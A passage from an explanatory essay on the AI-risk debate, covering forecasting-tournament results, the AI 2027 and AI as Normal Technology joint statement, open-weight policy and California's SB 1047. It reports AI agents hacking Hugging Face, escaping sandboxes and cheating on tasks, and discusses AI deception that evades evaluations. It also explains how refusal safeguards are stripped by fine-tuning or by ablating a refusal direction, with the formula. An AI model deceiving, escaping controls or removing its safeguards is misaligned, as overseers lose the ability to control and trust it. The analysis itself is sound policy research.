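| When AI causes severe harm | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
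| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The last row implies a 30% chance of severe harm within 1,000 years for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time.

The two groups do agree on this, but they were mostly thinking of different harms. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. The skeptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. They put the chance of this by 2100 at 4%, compared with the concerned group's 2%. No one has a record of accurate forecasts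 over 1,000 years, or even over 77 years.

The two groups disagreed about the risk this century even when the question didn't require nearly everyone to die. When the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was still 1% among the skeptics and 32% among the worried experts.

The groups were furthest apart on when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but human control for another 350 years, because they thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and machines would take longer to master physical work than mental work. They also thought that people might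 develop powerful AI and not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. They gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% from the concerned group. The idea that people would hold back resembles LeCun's confidence that they would give up on AI they couldn't make safe, and competition makes both doubtful.

### How much is a theoretical argument worth?

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups also disagreed about how to predict unusual events. The skeptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. One skeptic, Gus, had studied the case for instrumental convergence and believed such thought experiments deserved "a high degree of skepticism". The concerned group trusted theory more and historical averages less, because they thought AI would be unlike earlier technologies. They found it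 most useful to compare AI to the arrival of humans, after which many large mammals died out.

This difference affected their forecasts. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, but the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs.

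Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that both sides multiplied probabilities, but for opposite outcomes. Skeptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned listed what would have to go right for it to survive. If a list has five items, each with a 50% chance, all five happen only about 3% of the time. Starting from the skeptics' list therefore gives about a 3% chance of extinction, while starting from the other gives about a 3% chance of survival. Arithmetic can't settle which list to start from, and the disagreement over that is partly about the burden of proof.

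### How far to trust the study

Each group had only 11 people, so some of the results could depend on who happened to take part. To check this, the institute repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the participants, with repeats allowed. The concerned group's best cruxes stayed near the top, but the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely due to chance.

The way the institute chose the skeptics is a bigger problem. It picked people who had given low estimates in a tournament designed to persuade them, so anyone the arguments had won over was unlikely to qualify. The project is therefore good evidence that committed people rarely convert each other, but we can't infer much from it about how undecided people would respond.

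Open Philanthropy's role in recruitment also drew on its staff's judgment, and they may have recommended people whose worries resembled their own. But critics of the tournament had complained that it lacked people who could argue well for AI risk, and the funder's staff were well placed to find some. Their involvement may have made the concerned group less typical of worried experts, but it is hard to see how it would explain why the skeptics held firm.

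The skeptics also spent more than twice as long as the concerned group, with extra reading and question sessions about the other side's case. The concerned group had no equivalent sessions on skeptical arguments. If exposure to arguments were enough to change minds, the skeptics should have moved more, and they didn't. But the concerned group may have had too little time with the skeptics' arguments to test them fairly.

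The forecasts about cruxes are probably the weakest part. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe to 37%. When the institute asked again and allowed an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Participants were also poor at predicting their own reactions. The concerned group often said new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention.

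The wording of the METR question also confused a reader who commented on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute. The reader thought that, on one interpretation, a model built for specialised hardware would need the skills of a team of human engineers.

### What had happened by late 2026

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover tests for language models.

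| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is awkward for the skeptics of 2023, nine of whom were superforecasters from this tournament, because their argument relied partly on progress being slow. But all four results reflect the same unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models, so they aren't independent tests.

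The experts had no such advantage outside AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. That gives some support to the skeptics' expectation that the world changes slowly, though this expectation was least reliable for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so these results don't show whether 0.12% or 20% is closer to the truth.

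Of the cruxes from 2023, the one about mathematics is the most clearly out of date. The question was whether by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open mathematical problems. The skeptics had put the chance at 20% and the concerned group at 10%, but neither group considered the question very informative about the risk. A yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and it would make the median concerned participant slightly less worried.

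The answer to the question about alignment researchers seems likely to be no. Christiano now warns of a takeover within three years, and Soares has co-written a book that predicts extinction. If neither changes his view by 2030, a yes would require Nanda, Ngo and Shah all to halve their estimates. A no would widen the gap between the two groups, because the concerned group would become more worried and most of the skeptics wouldn't react.

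Another crux was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it had sought power, which could include hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents seem to have done this in July 2026, when they hacked Hugging Face, but the answer is yes only if the developer also tried to disable or destroy the system in response. The incident doesn't settle the METR question either, because that requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities.

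The two sides might still disagree even if the answer were clearly yes. Rosenberg and colleagues had warned that people who think AI is safe would tend to imagine harmless ways the answer could be yes, while those who fear it would imagine alarming ones. LeCun and Bengio disagreed about the events of that summer in much the same way.

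## What did the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree on?

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that the next few years will probably look fairly ordinary, and that governments should adopt a list of moderate policies whichever side turns out to be right. The two sides still disagreed about whether AI will transform the world within a decade. Their joint statement of November 2025 has eleven points, but only a few count as concessions, because on most of them at least one side was repeating something it already believed.

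### Two texts from April 2025

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, a Californian research group that Daniel Kokotajlo directs. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes Kokotajlo's story, in which AI agents outdo people at virtually every task within two years and the United States and China fall into an arms race. The scenario's summary, which a forum user named Manuel reposted, predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as something so detailed could be. Vague predictions are more likely to come true, but he thought it was valuable to work through a specific one even if it was unlikely.

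Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the opposing text, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute about two weeks later, by coincidence. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not trivial. They divided progress into four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies turn it into products; people start using the products; and eventually firms and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a new method may do little to hurry the changes in firms and laws.

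Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently. They thought AI was following the same course. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

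Progress is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, by collecting data as they drive, but this took over two decades because nobody could let them crash millions of times. Hospitals have reason to be careful too. One tool for predicting sepsis relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat it. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals.

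Narayanan and Kapoor also expected people to keep control of AI with methods engineers already use, such as audits, live monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. They thought people would notice dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

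AI as Normal Technology calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The comparison describes the uncertainty well, but it is an odd reason to give a risk less attention, because astronomers took that chance seriously enough to keep measuring.

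In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejected six theses from *AI as Normal Technology*, including slow diffusion, strict speed limits and the idea that control is enough without alignment.

### A search for disagreements

In July 2025 Kapoor, Carlini and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* went to a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They tried to find near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, but to everyone's surprise they could not. Carlini based his draft of the joint statement on conversations there and elsewhere, according to Asterisk.

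The failure was encouraging for cooperation, but it also means that it will be harder to tell which side is right. If both sides give an event an 80% chance, seeing it happen doesn't support one side over the other. Observers may therefore learn little from events before 2029, and a government that waited until then to prepare for the *AI 2027* scenario would have lost several years. The five authors said they were working on measurements that would distinguish the two futures sooner.

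### What they expected before 2029

All five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded little by agreeing to this, because they had argued in April that benchmarks mostly fail to measure useful work. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards remembering facts, so the score is weak evidence that GPT-4 could practise law. Someone who believes this can accept that AI will get perfect scores and still expect lawyers to keep their jobs.

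*AI 2027* conceded more on everyday tasks. None of the five writers would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't send the customer to London by accident, whereas an AI might get lost on the website, book nothing and then lie about it. A footnote limits the concession. *AI 2027*'s position was that developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

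*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. *AI 2027* accepted this "only barely", since Kokotajlo's median date was 2030. Both expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

Neither side had to change its position to agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity from the start, and *AI 2027* predicts that AI will soon have a far bigger impact than that.

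### What if strong AGI comes soon?

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. They accepted that their framework would then have failed or would no longer be useful.

This sentence, the most striking in the statement, follows almost directly from the definition of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep working because whenever a machine takes over one task, people can move to another. Strong AGI would by definition learn and adapt at least as well as the best humans, so it could move to the new task too. They would not endorse the sentence without the "if", because they don't expect strong AGI any time soon.

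It still gives their opponents a new premise. In April, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that their case for slow effects would hold no matter how much progress in AI methods sped up. They can no longer use that argument to reassure people about a world where companies are already deploying strong AGI, and have to argue instead that strong AGI won't exist by 2035.

AI as Normal Technology argues that whether a system is strong AGI depends on its environment as well as on the system itself, so nobody can finish building one in a laboratory by making language models bigger. It would have to learn from the real world, as self-driving cars did, and its progress would be limited by how quickly it could gain that experience. A commenter on the Asterisk statement doubted that this would be much of a limit, since the world is already full of sensors, deployed AI systems and records of people using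 them. That seems right for booking travel, where an AI can easily make many attempts. It is less convincing for a new drug, because a trial takes a long time however much data the AI has already seen.

If two people agree on how dangerous strong AGI would be, they can still disagree about the risk over the next decade because they expect it to arrive at different times. Suppose one person gives strong AGI a 5% chance of arriving within a decade and another gives it 60%, and both think it would then bring a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. Their estimates of the risk by this route are 1% and 12%, and differ only because of the arrival date. These numbers are invented. The five authors have not agreed on a figure like one in five, and their statement contains no probability of catastrophe.

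Narayanan and Kapoor made their view easier to test by naming an event that would prove them wrong. But they had also written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even afterwards. If so, the two sides could end up arguing over whether the event had happened.

The *AI 2027* authors accepted a conditional as well, that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Their reason was that automating part of a process leaves the rest as a bottleneck. Suppose AI does 70% of the work in AI research instantly, while people do the other 30% at their old speed. Research then goes

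1 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3 times as fast.

When 90% of the work is automated, it can go at most ten times as fast, and only full automation removes the limit set by the work people still do. But tenfold progress would hardly feel normal. The *AI 2027* team seems to have seen this problem, because it added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. The footnote doesn't specify how long before, which makes the team's concession weaker than it looks.

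### The policies

The statement's other six points are about what companies and governments should do.

| What they agreed | Who gave ground |
|---|---|
| Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Each side, on half of it |
| Current AI must not control critical systems | Neither |
| Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers | Neither |
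| Governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing | Neither |
| It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy | The *AI 2027* authors, slightly |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The most valuable concession concerns alignment. In April Narayanan and Kapoor had called deception by AI "a mere engineering problem". In November they accepted that on the current trajectory AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. This weakens their argument about the paperclip robot, which relied on bad systems failing in minor jobs before anyone gave them major ones. They could reply that ordinary use reveals more than laboratory tests, but a system that behaves well only until it has enough power would pass both.

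*AI 2027* conceded in return that people need ways of controlling AI that work even if nobody solves alignment. It limited this concession to weaker systems because it expects such controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

Both sides agree for now that AI should be banned from controlling critical systems, which they take to cover nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions, but they may disagree later. *AI 2027* accepts that it might eventually make sense to hand over important decisions to systems rigorously shown to be safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

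In November, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their April essay's recommendations on transparency and government expertise, and three of their opponents from AI 2027 endorsed the same recommendations. The essay had called for transparency requirements, more technical experts in government, and protection for researchers and whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that these measures would help whatever happened, and they hoped that people with very different beliefs about AI could agree on them.

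The warning about a secret intelligence explosion came from the AI Futures Project, which had already published a post called "Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical". Narayanan and Kapoor conceded something by asking governments to look out for one, because they doubt that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence. But they already wanted companies to be more open, so the concession committed them to very little new.

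In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on the policies both camps supported, such as transparency, auditing and safe harbours for safety research. They blamed the American government's difficulty with ordinary lawmaking, which needs many people to cooperate. So experts' disagreement about extinction was not the main obstacle to these policies.

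### What they left open

All five authors accept that a good benchmark score doesn't make an AI good at a job, but they disagree about how large the gap is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that humans will remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which tests AI on research engineering, as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

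Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* but didn't sign the joint statement, has proposed a way to measure part of this dispute. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. If AI could do those jobs in 2030 and did half of them by 2032, the gap would be two years. The history of electricity suggests the gap would last decades. Alexander also gives some weight to dates past 2045, partly because smart people like Narayanan and Kapoor think they are possible. This is a modest concession, but few people in these debates openly say that an opponent's judgment has affected their forecast.

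The disagreement about control is more serious. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Suppose a company gives an AI travel agent a payment card with a $2,000 limit and no access to its other accounts. Even if the AI has terrible goals, the company can lose only $2,000 through the card. This is sensible, and it works as long as the AI can't get around the limit. *AI 2027* predicts that a superhuman AI could, and the agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026 were not generally superhuman. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer, as LeCun did, that those sandboxes were badly designed.

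Companies also need a reason to adopt the controls, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide much of it. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most careful company, did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that market forces failed to make social media safer, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Market forces would work even less well against an AI takeover, since nobody could punish the company afterwards.

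### The forecasts in late 2026

A year after the statement, the forecast about benchmarks looks right, since AI has largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025. The forecast about booking flights is for 2029, so it is too early to judge. But the agents that cheated on their tasks in the summer of 2026 behaved rather like the hypothetical agent that lies about its booking.

The economic evidence mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. In their May essay they cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI had rising employment and wages. Programming is the main exception. Kokotajlo (2026) points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. But programmers already work on computers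 and can test the results at once, so the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe on how fast AI spreads should be weakest in programming. Sales are also weak evidence that firms have reorganised around a tool.

In the same April update, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo had only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so he may no longer agree.

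The forecast now most in doubt is that in early 2029 AI would not be able to discover new science independently. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly outperforming the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which is thought to mean impractically slow for large cases. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

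On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a post by Yudkowsky quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

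A defender of the forecast could question whether the AI worked independently. Alpöge was involved throughout, though he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The Unique Games proof is a harder case for the defender because the AI produced it. People presumably chose the problem, but human scientists also work on problems set by others.

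Another possible defence is that these proofs aren't discoveries in the full sense. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, and no human has read all 17 million lines. That is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians have gained, but nobody knew in October that the Riemann hypothesis was true and now everyone does, so it would be strange to say that nothing had been discovered.

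The best defence of the forecast is that mathematics isn't science. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, and that societies won't let AI speed these up much. A mathematical proof needs no experiment, and a computer can check it. So their reason for the forecast may still be sound for medicine and economics. But the statement made no exception for mathematics, and on an ordinary reading the forecast had failed more than two years before its date. All five signed the statement, but the error is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because the others had expected faster progress.

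None of the five appears to have commented publicly on what the proofs mean for the joint statement. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in 2025 that a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view, since they predict slow effects and not slow progress in the laboratory. They were equally unimpressed by people who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing. Their position is consistent, but it means that no mathematical result could count against them.

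Yudkowsky thought the proof mattered for the question they set aside. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including making better AI. It is now more useful to ask both sides how much of that work a computer can test without waiting for results from the outside world than to ask whether AI can pass another exam.

### Is there a middle ground?

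Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their guide why a compromise between the two texts is hard to find. They see each as a coherent worldview with its own account of how technology changes society, so someone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. If they are wrong, they expect to be "wrong wholesale". They also suggested that their own view might already be the middle ground, since hardly anyone outside Silicon Valley would consider comparing AI to electricity skeptical.

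People with incompatible theories can agree about the next three years, so the eleven points don't refute this. But the guide leaves more room for compromise than its authors suggest. They write that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a person could coherently accept one set and not the other. Thompson, for example, agrees that AI will change employment slowly but worries that it will soon be dangerous in many fields, because it brings new risks that even its developers don't know about. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a whole industry to reorganise.

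The guide also records a smaller concession from each side. Narayanan and Kapoor found the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" (2021) "eerily accurate", but he granted on a podcast that his predictions about social effects had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. His admission supports their view that AI's effects on society are harder to predict than its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, and now admitted that this was wrong. New features reach every user at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to adopt them, even if most decide not to.

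In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues at RAND (2026) start from what any good outcome would require, whereas the joint statement starts from forecasts. They argue that humanity needs two interdependent things to benefit from AI: a way for humans and AI to coexist in which people keep "meaningful agency", and a global security arrangement that keeps rival powers stable enough to build that coexistence. Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) describes the camps the RAND paper hopes to bring together as those who insist on rapid progress and those who see AI as an existential threat, but Narayanan and Kapoor belong to neither.

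The RAND paper covers competition between countries, which the joint statement leaves out. A government that fears a rival may ignore a transparency rule even if everyone at home supports it. It is easier to agree on a goal such as meaningful agency than on what would satisfy it. *AI 2027* might accept handing important decisions to an AI proved trustworthy, while Narayanan and Kapoor want people and institutions to keep control, and both sides could say they were protecting human agency.

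## How did the dispute move to open weights and regulation?

The speakers in Toronto were already arguing about policy in 2023, and lawmakers soon gave people like them specific proposals to argue about. People who disagree about the risk of extinction now support many of the same modest rules, such as requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. But their views on that risk still largely determine whether they would ban the most advanced AI or deliberately slow it down.

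### Open AI or proof of safety?

LeCun spent part of his opening statement at the Munk Debate arguing for open AI. According to Video Highlight's machine-generated summary, he wanted future systems to work like Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing knowledge and checking it. He thought this openness would make AI trustworthy and people smarter.

Tegmark wanted companies to prove a powerful system was safe before releasing it. He told Griffiths that a company with a new medicine has to "first persuade experts at the FDA", the American drug regulator, whereas AI was a "total wild west" (interview in The Hub). He said drug companies had also asked people to trust them in the 1950s, until scandals led politicians to create the FDA. His dates are wrong, but the history supports his argument. The FDA already existed in 1938, when Congress gave it the power to demand proof of safety after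 a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. Bengio compared AI companies to fossil fuel companies, whose profits also conflicted with what society needed, and wanted governments to step in.

A speaker, probably LeCun, accepted that AI products need safety tests and certification, as driving systems in cars already do. So the two sides mostly disagreed about what should need permission. Releasing a model openly is a hard case because anyone can then study the model, like a published paper, or use it, like a drug on sale.

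This was the mixing of risk and policy that Byrnes complained about. He thought people often hear "this is a big problem" as a demand for drastic government action. Mitchell's views show why the two should be separate, since she denied any existential threat yet told Griffiths she was "very optimistic about our governments trying to regulate AI". A viewer suggested in *Munk Debate on AI* that a better motion would have been that researchers should open source frontier models (the most advanced ones), which would at least have made the speakers defend a policy.

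### What a company releases

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights and a small program for running it. The company usually withholds the training data and much of the training code, so some programmers object when LeCun and others call such models "open source".

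With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers send their questions there. The company can watch for misuse, block a user, correct a fault for everyone or withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy that somebody else is running. As The Next Web explains, a company can't unpublish a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave them out. Others are in the weights themselves, which the developer has trained to make the model refuse harmful requests. A user can reverse much of that training with a few hundred examples of the model complying, at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

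An even quicker method doesn't need any training. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. If *x* is the activity at some point and *r* is that direction, with length 1, a user can replace *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*.

Suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the second number measures the tendency to refuse. The formula changes the activity to (3, 0), which removes the refusal and leaves the rest unchanged. Real models have thousands of such numbers, but the calculation is the same.

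Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a sturdier safeguard, because a user then has to teach it to the model. This works better for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, than for general skills such as programming, which attackers and defenders both need.

### Who should hold the weights?

LeCun supports openness mainly because he fears a few companies controlling what everyone reads. In 2024 he called this concentration of power "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Friedman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A year later he told an audience in Geneva that people would eventually use AI assistants for all their dealings with the digital world. He said they would need a wide choice of assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press (Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). He also argued that openness speeds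 up research and makes software safer, because more people examine it.

Even Meta's leaders disagreed about releasing models openly. According to LeCun's account in French Tech Journal, they debated every week whether to open the company's Llama 2 model, and he and another executive, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for release. Mark Zuckerberg eventually agreed. By 2026 Meta had become much less open, and Chinese companies were releasing the best open models.

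In July 2026 the Chinese open model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models. Reports followed that some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Technology companies responded on 24 July with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights let a business adapt a model to its own needs, keep its data to itself and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argued that relying on a handful of closed models creates "single points of failure", and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed by early August, including OpenAI, which joined late.

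Anthropic didn't sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. LeCun had already accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". Amodei answered such accusations in a post for Anthropic on 27 July, saying the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good.

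Each side conceded something useful to the other. The companies that signed the letter admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. That is the main premise of the case against open weights. Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also accepted that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals.

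They still dispute whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. LeCun's main dispute with those who fear misuse was also about whether defenders' AI would prevail. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers, especially in biology, where making a virus might be quick but protecting people from it takes years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to determine which are too dangerous to release.

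Amodei and LeCun also both worry most about concentrated power. LeCun fears power in the hands of a few companies, while Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Amodei pointed out that such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so whether anyone publishes the weights hardly matters to this risk. He would rather stop such governments from buying advanced chips.

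Critics noticed that Amodei's position suits a company that sells access to closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objected to his complaints about distillation (training one model on another's answers) because AI companies had themselves been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. But many of the letter's signatories would also profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on. These commercial interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they don't show which side is right.

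Mishcon de Reya also pointed out that the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 involved OpenAI's own models during an internal test, not open-weight models. This is good evidence that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe. But OpenAI could shut its agents down, whereas nobody could have stopped them all if thousands of people had been running copies.

### How much does a release add?

Defenders of open weights often ask people to judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues set out a version of this test in 2024, asking researchers to name a specific threat, work out how dangerous it already was and how well existing defences coped, and then estimate what an open model would add. LeCun made this kind of argument when he told TIME that would-be attackers could get the same information from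 Google.

Suppose a criminal has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack with textbooks and a search engine, and a 1.3% chance with a newly released model. The model's marginal risk is the difference, 0.3 percentage points, not the whole 1.3%. If an older open model already gives the criminal a 1.2% chance, the new one adds only 0.1 points. A full account should also subtract any attacks that the new model helps defenders prevent.

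The test is fair to each release, but it can miss the effect of many releases together. If every new model raises the criminal's chance of success by a tenth compared with the one before, none of them looks alarming. After ten releases the chance is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start. The baseline also depends on who moves first. Once Kimi K3 was available, an American company could release an equally capable model and truthfully say that it had added almost nothing.

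Marginal risk is most useful for assessing misuse, which can be compared with what criminals already do with existing weapons. It is much less useful for assessing a machine that might escape human control. Nothing on Earth already poses that danger, so almost all of the risk would be marginal. The test therefore gives people who expect such a machine little reassurance about the models that matter most. Those who think it is fantasy have only misuse to measure. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's review of open weights recommended monitoring instead of restrictions.

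### California's first attempt

In 2024 California came close to regulating AI to prevent catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, was meant to stop people from using powerful models to cause "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train.

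Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then 10²⁶ calculations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so the bill covers the model. If chips become four times cheaper to use, the same training costs about $35 million. That is below the bill's minimum cost, so the bill no longer covers the model, although it is just as dangerous. An earlier version of the bill avoided this problem because it had no minimum cost, which Wiener added later to reassure startups. The earlier version also covered some models below the computing threshold, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*.

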